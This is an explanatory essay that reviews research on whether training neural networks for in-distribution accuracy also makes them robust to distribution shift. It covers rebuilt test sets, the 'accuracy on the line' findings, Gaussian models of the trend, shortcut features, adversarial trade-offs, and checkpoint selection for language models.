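# Does training neural networks for accuracy also make them robust? Evidence from computer vision and language models

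## The claim and the terms needed to test it

In machine learning, robustness is the degree to which a model keeps performing well when its inputs differ from the examples it learned from. A neural network is a program whose output depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the program gives the right answers on example data. Engineers mostly judge a trained network by its accuracy, the share of correct answers it gives on examples held back from training. High accuracy is good evidence that the network will perform well on similar data, but much weaker evidence that it will perform well on other kinds. Deployed models often receive other kinds of data, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner or users misspell their questions.

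Engineers rarely have a sample of the unfamiliar data in advance, so they may use accuracy as a stand-in for robustness. The argument for doing so has three steps. First, between 2018 and 2021, computer vision researchers compared large numbers of image classifiers and found that the more accurate ones usually did better on unfamiliar images too. Second, accuracy and resilience to altered inputs therefore go together. Third, an engineer who has several saved versions of a language model can keep the most accurate one and expect it to be the robust one. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) explicitly defends the second step for language models, stating that performance "serves as a meaningful signal of model robustness".

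The argument applies a comparison of many different image models to a choice among versions of a single text model. It could fail in the step from images to text or in the step from different models to versions of the same one.

### Distributions and checkpoints

A distribution is a source of examples, together with how often each kind of example appears. Engineers train a model on most of the examples they collect from one source and hold back the rest. In-distribution (ID) accuracy is the model's accuracy on the held-back examples. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is its accuracy on examples from a different source, or on altered versions of the original examples. A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on. Performance-driven training means training and tuning a model to score as high as possible on its task, with no separate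 objective for robustness.

At each training step, the software runs the model on a batch of examples, compares the outputs with the right answers and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It also periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. A run may produce ten or fifty checkpoints, but usually only one is deployed. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) uses "checkpoint selection" to mean deciding which checkpoint to keep from a completed run. An engineer can keep the last checkpoint, the one with the highest accuracy on held-out validation examples, or the one with the lowest validation loss. The loss is lower when the model assigns higher probability to the reference answers.

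Language models complicate the question because their training has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large general collection. In fine-tuning, engineers train it further on a narrower task. Fine-tuning on example answers is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People can also skip fine-tuning and give the pretrained model the task in a written instruction, called a prompt.

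When a model is pretrained and then fine-tuned, "in-distribution" (ID) could refer to the data from either stage. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, studied pretrained image models and used ID for the task-specific training data. This convention is workable, but under it, OOD data for a fine-tuned language model only has to differ from the fine-tuning data. The model may have seen similar data in pretraining. Suppose an engineer fine-tunes a model on questions about Wikipedia articles and then tests it on questions about product reviews. The reviews are OOD, although the pretraining text very likely contained many of them. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in the survey *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models*, list this breadth of pretraining data among the main differences between language models and earlier machine learning.

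### Correlation, cause and choice

The inference bundles together three claims, and each asks more of the evidence.

The weakest version of the claim is a correlation across models, in which those with higher in-distribution (ID) accuracy tend to have higher out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. To check it, researchers test many models on both kinds of data and plot one score against the other. Miller and colleagues define this precisely as the correlation property. A family of models has the property, for a given pair of distributions, when every model's OOD accuracy lies within a margin α of a fixed monotone function of its ID accuracy. If α is small, one can predict a model's OOD accuracy closely from its ID accuracy.

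A stronger, causal claim is that training a model for accuracy makes it more robust. A scatter plot of existing models can't establish this alone, because models that differ in accuracy also differ in other ways, including architecture, size and training data. For example, training on more photographs from more varied places may improve both accuracy and robustness without either improvement causing the other. To test the causal claim, researchers would need to hold the data and architecture fixed, raise ID accuracy through longer training or better tuning, and measure whether OOD accuracy also rises. It might not rise if the model relies on a shortcut feature, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. If one species in a collection of wildlife photographs appears only in front of one camera, the background there is a shortcut feature. A model that relies more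 on this background will gain ID accuracy and may lose accuracy at every other camera.

The engineer needs a third claim, which is a decision rule that the checkpoint with the highest ID accuracy in a run is also the most robust, or close to it. The other two claims don't imply this rule. Training for accuracy can cause robustness to increase over the whole run even if accuracy doesn't reliably rank the last ten checkpoints by robustness. The engineer chooses among those last ten, and their accuracies may be very close.

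If α is one percentage point, as Miller and colleagues conjecture for several image datasets, two checkpoints whose predicted OOD accuracies are less than two points apart can rank in either order on actual OOD accuracy without violating the correlation property. The ID accuracies are also uncertain. For a model that is right 90% of the time, accuracy measured on 1,000 examples has a standard error of about one point. Checkpoints from the same run tend to make the same mistakes, so comparing them is less noisy than that figure suggests, but some noise remains.

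The decision rule would work even if the causal claim were false, as long as accuracy and robustness ranked a run's checkpoints in the same order. It therefore needs a separate test, in which the rule picks a checkpoint without using the OOD data and that checkpoint's OOD accuracy is then compared with that of the alternatives. One measure is selection regret, the OOD accuracy lost by keeping the checkpoint a rule picks instead of the best available one. Another is the gain over keeping the last checkpoint. Chang and colleagues stress that these comparisons are separate. A rule that beats selection by validation loss may still do no better than keeping the last checkpoint, which requires no selection rule.

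Miller and colleagues conclude that if the shifted distributions have the correlation property with respect to the training distribution, the best model on the ID test set is also the best model for the shifted distributions. Strictly, this also requires a margin small enough not to change the ranking. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) states a similar condition for selecting models by validation accuracy, which assumes that training and test examples follow similar distributions.

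*Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that no rule using only data from the training sources is guaranteed to pick the most accurate checkpoint for every possible target. If two checkpoints give different answers to some input, one target environment could consist entirely of that input with the first checkpoint's answer as the correct label, and another could consist entirely of the same input with the second checkpoint's answer as the correct label. No checkpoint is best in both, and the source data don't show which environment the model will face. Selection by accuracy can therefore be reliable only for a stated range of shifts, so we need to define the kinds of shift.

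### Four kinds of altered input

Corruptions, such as noise, blur, fog and heavy image compression, degrade an input in ways that do not depend on the model being tested. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define corruption robustness as average accuracy over a set of corruptions, weighted by roughly how often each occurs in the real world. Their test set applies 15 types of corruption to photographs, each at five levels of severity.

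Adversarial changes are tailored to the model. For each image, an attacker searches all alterations below a fixed size for one that makes the classifier fail. Adversarial robustness is the share of images that the model still classifies correctly after this search. It measures the worst case, whereas corruption robustness measures an average. A model can do well on average even if almost every image has an alteration within the size limit that makes the model fail.

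Natural shifts come from newly collected data, not from edits to existing examples. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) includes a second test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, which researchers assembled by repeating the original procedure. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from text, the move from questions about Wikipedia articles to questions about Amazon reviews. Newly collected examples may simply be harder, or badly labelled, a problem that edited data mostly avoid. Taori and colleagues therefore concentrate on test sets whose labels people have checked, so that an ideal classifier should show no substantial gap in accuracy.

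Reworded prompts are the robustness problem specific to language models. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into word-level changes such as typos and split words, extra characters at the start or end, added context such as a persona, and paraphrase. The paper counts a change as preserving meaning if it leaves the expected answer the same and removes nothing needed to reach it.

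Corruptions, adversarial changes and reworded prompts are all perturbations, which are changes to an input that should leave the right answer unchanged. Each altered input can be compared with its original, which isn't possible under a natural shift because the new inputs aren't altered versions of earlier ones.

### Measures of robustness

The simplest measure is OOD accuracy, the share of right answers on the shifted data. The drop is ID accuracy minus OOD accuracy, so a smaller drop means a more robust model. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) allows the drop to be absolute, in percentage points, or relative, as a percentage of ID accuracy. The ratio is OOD accuracy divided by ID accuracy. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) uses this form of ratio for adversarial, corrupted and unfamiliar images. The relative drop is one minus the ratio, so the two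 measures rank models identically.

Effective robustness needs more machinery. When researchers plot OOD accuracy against ID accuracy for many models, the points often fall near a straight line, the linear trend, provided that they first stretch both axes. The probit scale does the stretching. It passes each accuracy through the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution, so that 50% becomes 0, about 84% becomes 1 and about 97.7% becomes 2, and small differences near the top of the range take up more room. (The logit scale does nearly the same job.) Taori and colleagues write β(x) for the OOD accuracy that the trend predicts at ID accuracy x, and define

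effective robustness = OOD accuracy − β(ID accuracy).

A model on the line scores zero, however accurate it is. They subtract to control for ID accuracy as a confounder, since a model may do better on shifted data merely because it does better on everything.

Two invented models show how the measures can rank models differently. Model A has 90% ID accuracy and 80% OOD accuracy; model B has 85% and 78%. The trend in this example is a line of slope 0.7 through the origin of the probit plot. Model A's ID accuracy of 90% is 1.28 on the probit scale. Multiplying by 0.7 gives about 0.90, which converts back to a predicted OOD accuracy of 81.5%. The same steps give 76.6% for model B.

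| Measure | Model A | Model B | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD accuracy | 80% | 78% | A |
| Drop | 10 points | 7 points | B |
| Ratio | 0.889 | 0.918 | B |
| Effective robustness | −1.5 points | +1.4 points | B |

The claim that the more accurate model is the more robust one is true of this pair on OOD accuracy but false on the other three measures. Model A, the more accurate model, would get 20 more right than model B on 1,000 shifted inputs. However, model B keeps more of its original accuracy under the shift and does better on shifted inputs than expected for a model with that original accuracy.

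All four are computed from accuracies, which can stay the same while individual answers change. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and after a rewording it gets ten of those wrong and ten of the others right. Its accuracy is still 80%, but at least 20 answers have changed. The flip rate measures this instability as the share of inputs on which a model's answer changes under a perturbation. Hendrycks and Dietterich call that share the flip probability, and use "flip rate" for the share divided by that of AlexNet, an older reference network. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues use a stricter criterion, counting a model as robust on a question only if its answers agree across every version. A model can be stable without being right. For example, a classifier that gives the same answer to every input never flips. The framework in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large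 Language Models* (2024) therefore allows for a model that is robust but performs poorly.

### Three views

The first view, represented by Miller and colleagues, is that raising ID accuracy reliably raises OOD accuracy across a wide range of models and shifts. The second is that accuracy does not determine robustness, and that pursuing accuracy alone can reduce robustness. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) supports this view with its findings on adversarial changes. The third view, found in the work of Taori and colleagues and in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), is that robustness beyond what accuracy predicts comes chiefly from the training data, especially its diversity.

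## First view: raising accuracy raises robustness

The evidence for this view began as a check for overfitting to test sets. By 2018, researchers had spent years tuning image classifiers to score well on the same few public test sets, so the high scores might have come partly from fitting those particular images. If so, the newest and highest-scoring models would show little advantage on new images.

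### The rebuilt test sets

In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) tested this by making a new test set for CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 very small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. The CIFAR-10 images came from an archive of 80 million images filed under search keywords, and many suitable ones remained unused. Recht and colleagues traced each CIFAR-10 image to its keyword and kept the 25 most common keywords in each class, which cover more than 95% of the collection. One author then picked about 9,000 candidates, following the instructions given to the original student labellers, and a second author removed the unclear ones. From the rest they sampled about 2,000 images, with keywords in the original proportions, and removed near-duplicates. They ran no classifier on the new images until the set was finished,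 so no model could influence the selection.

All the models did worse on the new images. The accuracy of widely used networks fell from about 93% to about 85%, and most deep networks lost between 4 and 10 percentage points. But the models' ranking hardly changed, and most of the 30 moved three places or fewer.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale. They collected 10,000 new images for ImageNet from the photo-sharing site Flickr, where the originals came from, and paid crowd workers to confirm the labels. The models spanned a decade of research and ranged from 21% to 83% accuracy on the original images. They lost 11 to 14 points on the new ImageNet images, and 3 to 15 on the new CIFAR-10 images. Straight lines summarised both sets of results well:

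CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

The 95% confidence intervals for the slopes, 1.63 to 1.76 and 1.07 to 1.19, both lie above 1, so each point gained on the original test brings more than a point on the new one. On the CIFAR-10 line, a model with 90% original accuracy gets about 79.4% on the new images and a model with 98% gets about 92.9%, so the drop shrinks from 10.6 points to 5.1. If researchers had merely been fitting the old test images, later models would have gained less than a point on the new test for each point on the original. Recht and colleagues concluded that "model robustness improves with increasing accuracy".

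Recht and colleagues suspected that the drop came from small differences in how people had chosen the images. Each crowd worker saw a grid of candidate images and selected those that showed the target class. The researchers built three versions of the new ImageNet test, all with correct labels, that differed in how many workers had selected each image. Average accuracy was 11.8 points below the original on the hardest version, 3.2 points below on the middle one and 2.1 points above on the easiest. The models still lay close to a straight line in all three cases, so a shift could change average accuracy by about 14 points without disturbing the trend.

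The ranking was less dependable among models that were nearly tied. On ImageNet, the model that ranked first on the original images (82.9%) came third on the new ones, and the model that ranked fourth (82.5%) came first, though both scored 72.2% on the new images after rounding. On CIFAR-10, in the 2018 study, two versions of one network scored 97.0% and 97.1% on the original test but 91.4% and 93.0% on the new one. The margin of error on 2,000 images is about a point either way, so chance may account for much of that difference. The last checkpoints of one training run may be just as close in accuracy.

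### Three thousand models

A rebuilt test set introduces only a mild shift, because its makers try to avoid any. Miller and colleagues asked whether the line would still hold under larger shifts. They plotted OOD accuracy against ID accuracy on the probit scale, across more than 3,000 trained models and 100,000 test-set evaluations. The models included nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the label of the most similar training image, as well as random forests, convolutional networks and transformers.

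R² is the share of the variation in OOD accuracy, here on the probit scale, that the fitted line accounts for. A perfect fit has an R² of 1.

| Training data | Shifted data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, the test set of Recht and colleagues | 0.995 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a second rebuilt test set | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes with images from ImageNet | 0.991 | 949 |
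| CIFAR-10 | STL-10, a separate benchmark | 0.995 | 456 |
| CIFAR-10 | Test images with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| CIFAR-10 | Test images with altered brightness | 0.940 | 519 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, the test set of Recht and colleagues | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | Later years, scored on the worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Rendered household objects | New background textures | 0.975 | 39 |
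| Wildlife photographs (iWildCam) | New cameras, pretrained models | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife photographs (iWildCam) | New cameras, models trained from scratch | 0.536 | 63 |

Most of these fits are very close, and they cover real changes of time and place as well as laboratory ones. The trend in the last row is weaker, and the line accounts for only about half of the variation.

Existing theory did not predict such lines. The standard results bound the gap between ID and OOD accuracy by some measure of distance between the two distributions. If the distance is large, the bound allows a wide range of OOD accuracies. Miller and colleagues found OOD accuracies far below ID accuracies that could still, in the best cases, be predicted from ID accuracy to within one or two percentage points.

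Miller and colleagues also varied one ingredient of training at a time, which provides evidence about causation as well as correlation. On CIFAR-10, they changed the hyperparameters, which are settings the engineer chooses, such as the number of layers and the size of each weight update. They cut the training set from 50,000 images to as few as 1,000, and they tested a network after each of 350 passes through the training data. Each change moved models along the existing line, with an R² above 0.99 on CIFAR-10.2, CINIC-10 and the fog images. The same held for average accuracy on satellite images, and R² stayed above 0.91 for accuracy in the worst region.

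This is the best evidence for the view because training longer or on more data of the same kind raised both accuracies. However, the evidence covers whole training runs and doesn't address the choice among the last few checkpoints.

*CNS-Bench* (2025) applied the same reasoning to model size. It tested image classifiers under gradually increasing changes to the image and found that larger models lost less accuracy. When it controlled for ID accuracy, however, the correlation between size and OOD accuracy within one family of models was negative, at −0.358. The larger models did better under shift because they were more accurate to begin with, and their additional parameters brought no further benefit.

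### A setting in which the line must appear

Miller and colleagues also gave a simple mathematical setting that produces a linear trend. It has two equally common classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. Each input x is a list of d numbers. Inputs of class y follow a normal distribution centred on yμ, with variance σ² in every direction, so the two classes form round clouds around μ and −μ. A linear classifier with weights θ outputs +1 if the weighted sum θᵀx is positive and −1 if it is negative.

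The classifier is right whenever y × θᵀx is positive. This quantity is a weighted sum of normal variables, so it is normal too. Its mean is θᵀμ and its standard deviation is σ‖θ‖, where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. The chance that a normal variable is positive is Φ(mean ÷ standard deviation), where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution. The probit scale undoes Φ, which leaves

probit(ID accuracy) = θᵀμ / (σ‖θ‖).

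On this scale, then, accuracy is simply the ratio of the classifier's signal to its noise.

Now shift the data. Let the new centre be μ′ = αμ + βΔ and the new standard deviation σ′ = γσ. The number α moves the two clouds closer together or further apart, γ makes them wider or narrower, and βΔ pushes their centres in a random direction Δ of length 1. Putting the new values into the formula gives

probit(OOD accuracy) = (α/γ) × probit(ID accuracy) + (β/γσ) × (θᵀΔ/‖θ‖).

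The first term is a straight line through the origin with slope α/γ, and the slope is the same for every classifier. The second term is a classifier's deviation from that line. It depends on θᵀΔ/‖θ‖, the cosine of the angle between the weights and the random push. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed in advance, so this cosine is close to zero. Its typical size is 1/√d. The theorem puts a bound on the deviation: with probability at least 1 − δ, it is no larger than

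(β/γσ) × √(2 log(2/δ) / d).

The proof holds for any training method, as long as θ is independent of Δ. Any classifier trained only on the original data meets that condition, which would explain why classifiers trained by such different methods fall on the same line.

Miller and colleagues simulated the setting with d = 100,000, α = 0.7, β = 0.5, γ = 1 and σ of about 0.03. These values give a slope of 0.7 and a typical deviation of 0.05 on the probit scale, or a little over one percentage point for a model with 80% OOD accuracy. Nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests followed the same line in the simulation, although the proof covers only linear classifiers. With a slope of 0.7 and no deviation, the conversion is as follows.

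| ID accuracy | On the probit scale | Times 0.7 | OOD accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.524 | 0.367 | 64.3% | 5.7 points |
| 80% | 0.842 | 0.589 | 72.2% | 7.8 points |
| 90% | 1.282 | 0.897 | 81.5% | 8.5 points |
| 95% | 1.645 | 1.151 | 87.5% | 7.5 points |
| 99% | 2.326 | 1.628 | 94.8% | 4.2 points |

OOD accuracy rises at every step in the table, as the first view predicts, but the drop grows until ID accuracy reaches about 88% and then shrinks. The CIFAR-10 models of Recht and colleagues ranged from 83% to 98%, mostly in the region where the drop shrinks. A slope of 0.7 on the probit scale is compatible with a slope above 1 on ordinary axes, since the four-point rise in ID accuracy from 95% to 99% comes with a rise of more than seven points in OOD accuracy.

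### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues reported several shifts without a clean linear trend, and the Gaussian setting helps to explain some of them.

One is plain random noise. When they added independent noise of equal strength to every pixel value of the CIFAR-10 test images, R² fell to 0.44. The simple setting assumes that the original data vary equally in all directions, and photographs don't. Neighbouring pixels tend to match, so images vary a great deal in some directions and very little in others. Write Σ for the covariance matrix that describes this uneven variation, and s² for the variance of the added noise. The two accuracies become

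probit(ID accuracy) = θᵀμ / √(θᵀΣθ)

probit(OOD accuracy) = θᵀμ / √(θᵀΣθ + s²‖θ‖²).

The ratio between them now depends on θ, so no single slope fits every classifier. A classifier can gain ID accuracy by relying on directions in which the original data hardly vary, but the added noise is much larger than the original variation in those directions. In one of the paper's simulations, the variance was 0.005 in the low-variance directions and 0.5 in the others, and the added noise had variance 0.125. The noise therefore multiplies the variance by 26 in the low-variance directions but only by 1.25 in the others. If two classifiers both have 90% ID accuracy, but one uses only the low-variance directions and the other uses only the rest, the formula gives OOD accuracies of about 60% and 87%, respectively.

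If this explanation is right, the linear trend should return when the added noise has the same covariance as the images, because such noise multiplies the variation in every direction by the same factor. Miller and colleagues tested this on real images, and R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93. This is the strongest support for the Gaussian account, because they changed only the property that matters in the theory.

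Adversarial changes break a different assumption, that the shift is independent of the classifier. An attacker who knows θ can choose Δ to point against it, so the cosine is no longer close to zero. In the simulation with slope 0.7, a push 3% as long as the random one, aimed at a classifier with 90% ID accuracy, would cut its OOD accuracy from about 81.5% to about 66%. Real networks show the same pattern. Miller and colleagues note that ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers keep between 0% and 10% accuracy under a standard attack, whereas a network trained to resist the attack keeps about 65%, with 91% on unaltered images. Pretraining can also break independence, but in a way that improves robustness, if the additional data contain information about the shift.

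The most serious exception is Camelyon17, a medical dataset of small image patches from lymph-node tissue, where the task is to say whether a patch contains tumour. The OOD patches come from a hospital that is absent from the training data and that stains and scans its slides differently. R² was only 0.40. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, OOD accuracy ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%, so ID accuracy would have been almost no help in choosing between them.

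Miller and colleagues tried several explanations:

- Random variation between training runs was not the cause. Averaging each model over ten runs left R² at 0.39.
- Stopping each run at the point where accuracy on ID validation data was best raised R² to 0.77. They could not say why.
- Randomly altering the colours of the training images, to imitate differences in staining, also raised R² to 0.77, and to 0.95 after averaging over ten runs. All the models then had high ID accuracy, so the tight fit may not extend to weaker ones.
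- Pretraining on ImageNet made the correlation weaker, with an R² of 0.05.

The colour result suggests that the models differed in how much they relied on stain colour, a difference that ID accuracy did not reflect. In the Gaussian setting, this would correspond to a shift along a direction that some classifiers use heavily and others do not use, so the cosine term would be large and vary from model to model. The paper does not derive this interpretation.

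Miller and colleagues looked instead at the test data. The whole dataset comes from 50 slides and the OOD test set from only ten, so thousands of patches are closely related. To imitate this, they took a few CIFAR-10.2 images and altered each one many times to fill a test set of 10,000. The linear fit was very poor with only one or two original images per class and improved greatly with 100 or more. A large test set can therefore contain too few independent examples to show a trend.

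Related images can also distort the ID accuracies in the plot. An earlier version of the wildlife dataset randomly split photographs from the same camera between training and ID test data. These cameras shoot in bursts, so some ID test images were nearly identical to training images. This broke the basic assumption that ID accuracy is measured on new examples. On that version, pretrained models clustered at high ID accuracy while their OOD accuracies varied widely. A later version separated the photographs by date, which restored much of the correlation.

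Other researchers have since found further counterexamples, among them *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), which concerns noisy data.

### Why models might share a line

The Gaussian setting can't be the whole explanation, because real networks are not linear classifiers and photographs don't follow a spherical Gaussian distribution. Another approach starts from the errors that models make.

Recht and colleagues sketched one such account in 2019. In it, each image has a difficulty τ, each model has a skill s, and the model classifies the image correctly with probability Φ(s − τ). If difficulty is normally distributed across a test set with mean m and variance v, the model's accuracy on that set is Φ((s − m)/√(v + 1)), which is linear in skill on the probit scale. This holds for any m and v, so plotting models' accuracies on two test sets against each other on that scale gives a straight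 line. The account assumes that an image is equally difficult for every model. Recht and colleagues warned against taking it as the true explanation, and Miller and colleagues objected that nobody knows what "difficulty" corresponds to in an actual image.

Instead of difficulty, Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, used a quantity they could measure. For any two models, they computed the share of images that the less accurate one gets right and the more accurate one gets wrong, which they call the dominance probability. It was below 9% for every pair among 66 ImageNet models, and below 5% for 76% of pairs. The more accurate models therefore got right most of the images that the less accurate ones did, along with others that those models missed.

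To see why this favours a line, suppose three models have ID accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, and each gets right everything that the weaker ones do. The second model also gets right a group of images that makes up 10% of the data, and the third adds another group of the same size. If each group becomes 12% of the shifted data, each 10-point gain in ID accuracy brings a 12-point gain in OOD accuracy, and the three points stay on a line. The points fall far from the line only if the shift changes the two groups' shares of the data by very different amounts. In an extreme case that Mania and Sra constructed, the second model's group grows to 40% of the shifted data and the third model's group disappears. The OOD accuracies are then 50%, 90% and 90%, which puts the middle model 20 points above the line through the other two.

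The account's second condition is therefore that the shift must not change the frequency of such groups too unevenly. Mania and Sra checked this on ImageNet and the rebuilt test set by taking the models three at a time and counting how often each pattern of right and wrong answers occurred. No pattern became more than 38% more common or more than 31% less common, apart from an allowance of under one percentage point.

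This second condition is not enough without the first. Three models with the same ID accuracies that made their mistakes independently could have OOD accuracies of 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6% under a shift of the same size. The middle model would then have lower OOD accuracy than the weakest one, so choosing between them by ID accuracy would pick the worse model under the shift. If each model got right every example that the weaker ones got right, the middle model could be at most 5.5 points from the line.

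These guarantees are loose. The real ImageNet models lie much closer to the trend, and the largest miss on the probit scale was about one point. For these datasets, the guarantee never falls below two points, however similar the models' accuracies are, so it can't rank models with nearly equal accuracies. Mania and Sra also can't explain the central fact that models resemble each other. The cause could be their training data, their architectures or something else. If it is shared training data, the line may describe only one generation of image classifiers trained on the same few collections.

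Newer theory has mostly refined the Gaussian setting. Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter (2025), in *Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data*, show that if a shift only rescales the distance between the classes or the overall noise, every linear classifier lies exactly on the line, in any number of dimensions. If the shift also changes the direction of the class centres or the shape of the noise, the line is approximate and appears only under further conditions and in the limit of many dimensions.

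They mainly study agreement, the rate at which two models give the same answer. Engineers can measure it on unlabelled data from where the model will be used. When accuracies follow a line, the agreement between pairs of models often follows the same line, so one can estimate OOD accuracy without labelling anything. Baek and colleagues prove that this works in their setting when models are accurate and not too similar, the data vary in many directions, and the shift is not too large.

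They also trained linear classifiers on image features from CLIP, a network pretrained on captioned pictures, and tested them on 19 corruptions of CIFAR-10. Under Gaussian noise, the linear fit between accuracy on the original images and accuracy on the corrupted ones had an R² of 0.93, compared with the 0.44 that Miller and colleagues found for models working from the images themselves. The experiments differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but they suggest that the same shift can produce a strong linear trend for one family of models and not for another. An engineer who relies on a published trend therefore needs to know that it came from models like their own.

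### How far the authors go

For shifts where ID and OOD accuracy follow a line, Miller and colleagues point out that ordinary progress on ID accuracy already brings better OOD accuracy. A method intended to improve robustness further should therefore show positive effective robustness. In an early example of a method that didn't, Recht and colleagues found that a CIFAR-10 model trained to resist adversarial changes fell almost exactly on the line formed by the ordinary models, so that training brought no additional benefit on the rebuilt test set.

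The formal conjecture in *Accuracy on the Line* is narrower than the general form of the first view. It covers only named pairs of datasets and models trained in the ordinary way on the ID data alone. It excludes pretrained models used without further training, because these followed a different trend on CIFAR-10. The authors also do not recommend working on ID accuracy alone, writing that it is unclear whether raising it is "the only way, or even the best way" to raise OOD accuracy.

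## Second view: accuracy does not determine robustness

Researchers who hold the second view accept that many image classifiers fall on a line when out-of-distribution accuracy is plotted against in-distribution (ID) accuracy. But they argue that two models can reach the same ID accuracy by relying on different features of the input, and that some of those features no longer predict the correct label when the data change.

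### Shortcut features

When an accurate model is not robust, the usual cause is a shortcut feature. *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, describes a medical case. Researchers trained a model to find collapsed lungs in X-rays, and many of the positive images showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube scores well on similar X-rays but can miss untreated patients. Ordinary training doesn't prevent this, because it rewards any cue that reduces error on the training examples. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) describes it as "empirical folk wisdom" that ordinary training relies on such cues.

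Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, use a simple model that makes the cost of a shortcut easy to calculate. Suppose a classifier must tell water birds from land birds. It has a core feature, the bird itself, which always matches the label, and a shortcut feature, the background, which matches the label in most training photographs. Both are noisy. The separability m of a feature is its squared signal-to-noise ratio, and a classifier that uses only that feature reads it correctly with probability Φ(√m). Let m₁ be the separability of the bird, m₂ that of the background, and τ the weight that the classifier gives to the background relative to the bird. Its accuracy is then

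Φ((m₁ + τm₂) / √(m₁ + τ²m₂)) where the background matches the label, and

Φ((m₁ − τm₂) / √(m₁ + τ²m₂)) where it does not.

Suppose m₁ = 1 and m₂ = 4, so the bird alone gives 84% accuracy and the background is much easier to recognise. Suppose also that the background matches the label in 95% of the training photographs but only half of the OOD ones.

| Weight on background (τ) | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Accuracy where the background misleads |
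|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.1 | 90.5% | 81.8% | 72.2% |
| 0.2 | 93.4% | 76.3% | 57.4% |
| 0.5 | 94.6% | 61.1% | 24.0% |

ID accuracy peaks at a weight of about 0.45, so training for accuracy moves the classifier towards the bottom rows of the table. Gaining the last 1.2 points of ID accuracy lowers OOD accuracy by 15 points.

However, the same formulas can produce a positive trend. If a better network detects the bird more clearly, so that m₁ rises from 1 to 4 while τ stays at 0.2, ID accuracy rises from 93.4% to 98.8% and OOD accuracy from 76.3% to 96.6%. The correlation is therefore positive when models differ mainly in how well they recognise birds, and negative when they differ mainly in how much they rely on backgrounds. Much of the disagreement between the first two views is about which kind of difference is more common in practice.

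### A task where accuracy rules out robustness

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust to attack. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature, x₁, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. It also has d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

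If there are d = 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, a single weak feature gives the right label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all of them has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. If p is 0.95, the strong feature alone is right 95% of the time. A classifier trained for accuracy will therefore rely heavily on the weak features.

Now let an attacker change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06. This is far too little to flip the strong feature, whose value is always +1 or −1, but it is enough to move the mean of every weak feature from ηy to −ηy. The average of the weak features then points to the wrong class 99.9% of the time. Tsipras and colleagues prove that this problem affects every possible classifier, including non-linear ones:

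if standard accuracy is at least 1 − δ, accuracy under attack is at most δ × p / (1 − p).

For p = 0.95 and 99% standard accuracy, the limit is 0.01 × 19, or 19%.

One can see why by counting. After the attack, an input whose strong feature is right looks exactly like an ordinary input from the other class whose strong feature is wrong. Such inputs make up 5% of the ordinary data. A classifier with 99% accuracy makes mistakes on only 1% of the data, so it gets at most a fifth of these inputs wrong. Under attack, 95% of inputs look like this, and the classifier answers correctly only where it would ordinarily have made a mistake. A fifth of 95% is 19%. (If all its ordinary mistakes are of this kind, it gets the other 5% of attacked inputs wrong.)

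The limit on accuracy under attack is 76% for a classifier with 96% standard accuracy and 95% for one with 95%. A classifier can reach the 95% limit by using the strong feature alone. In this task, gaining the last four points of standard accuracy means losing at least 76 points of accuracy under attack. More data would not help, because the conflict comes from the distribution itself. Tsipras and colleagues also show that a support vector machine, a standard linear method, gets more than 99% standard accuracy but less than 1% under attack, whereas training on attacked examples gives accuracy p with or without an attack.

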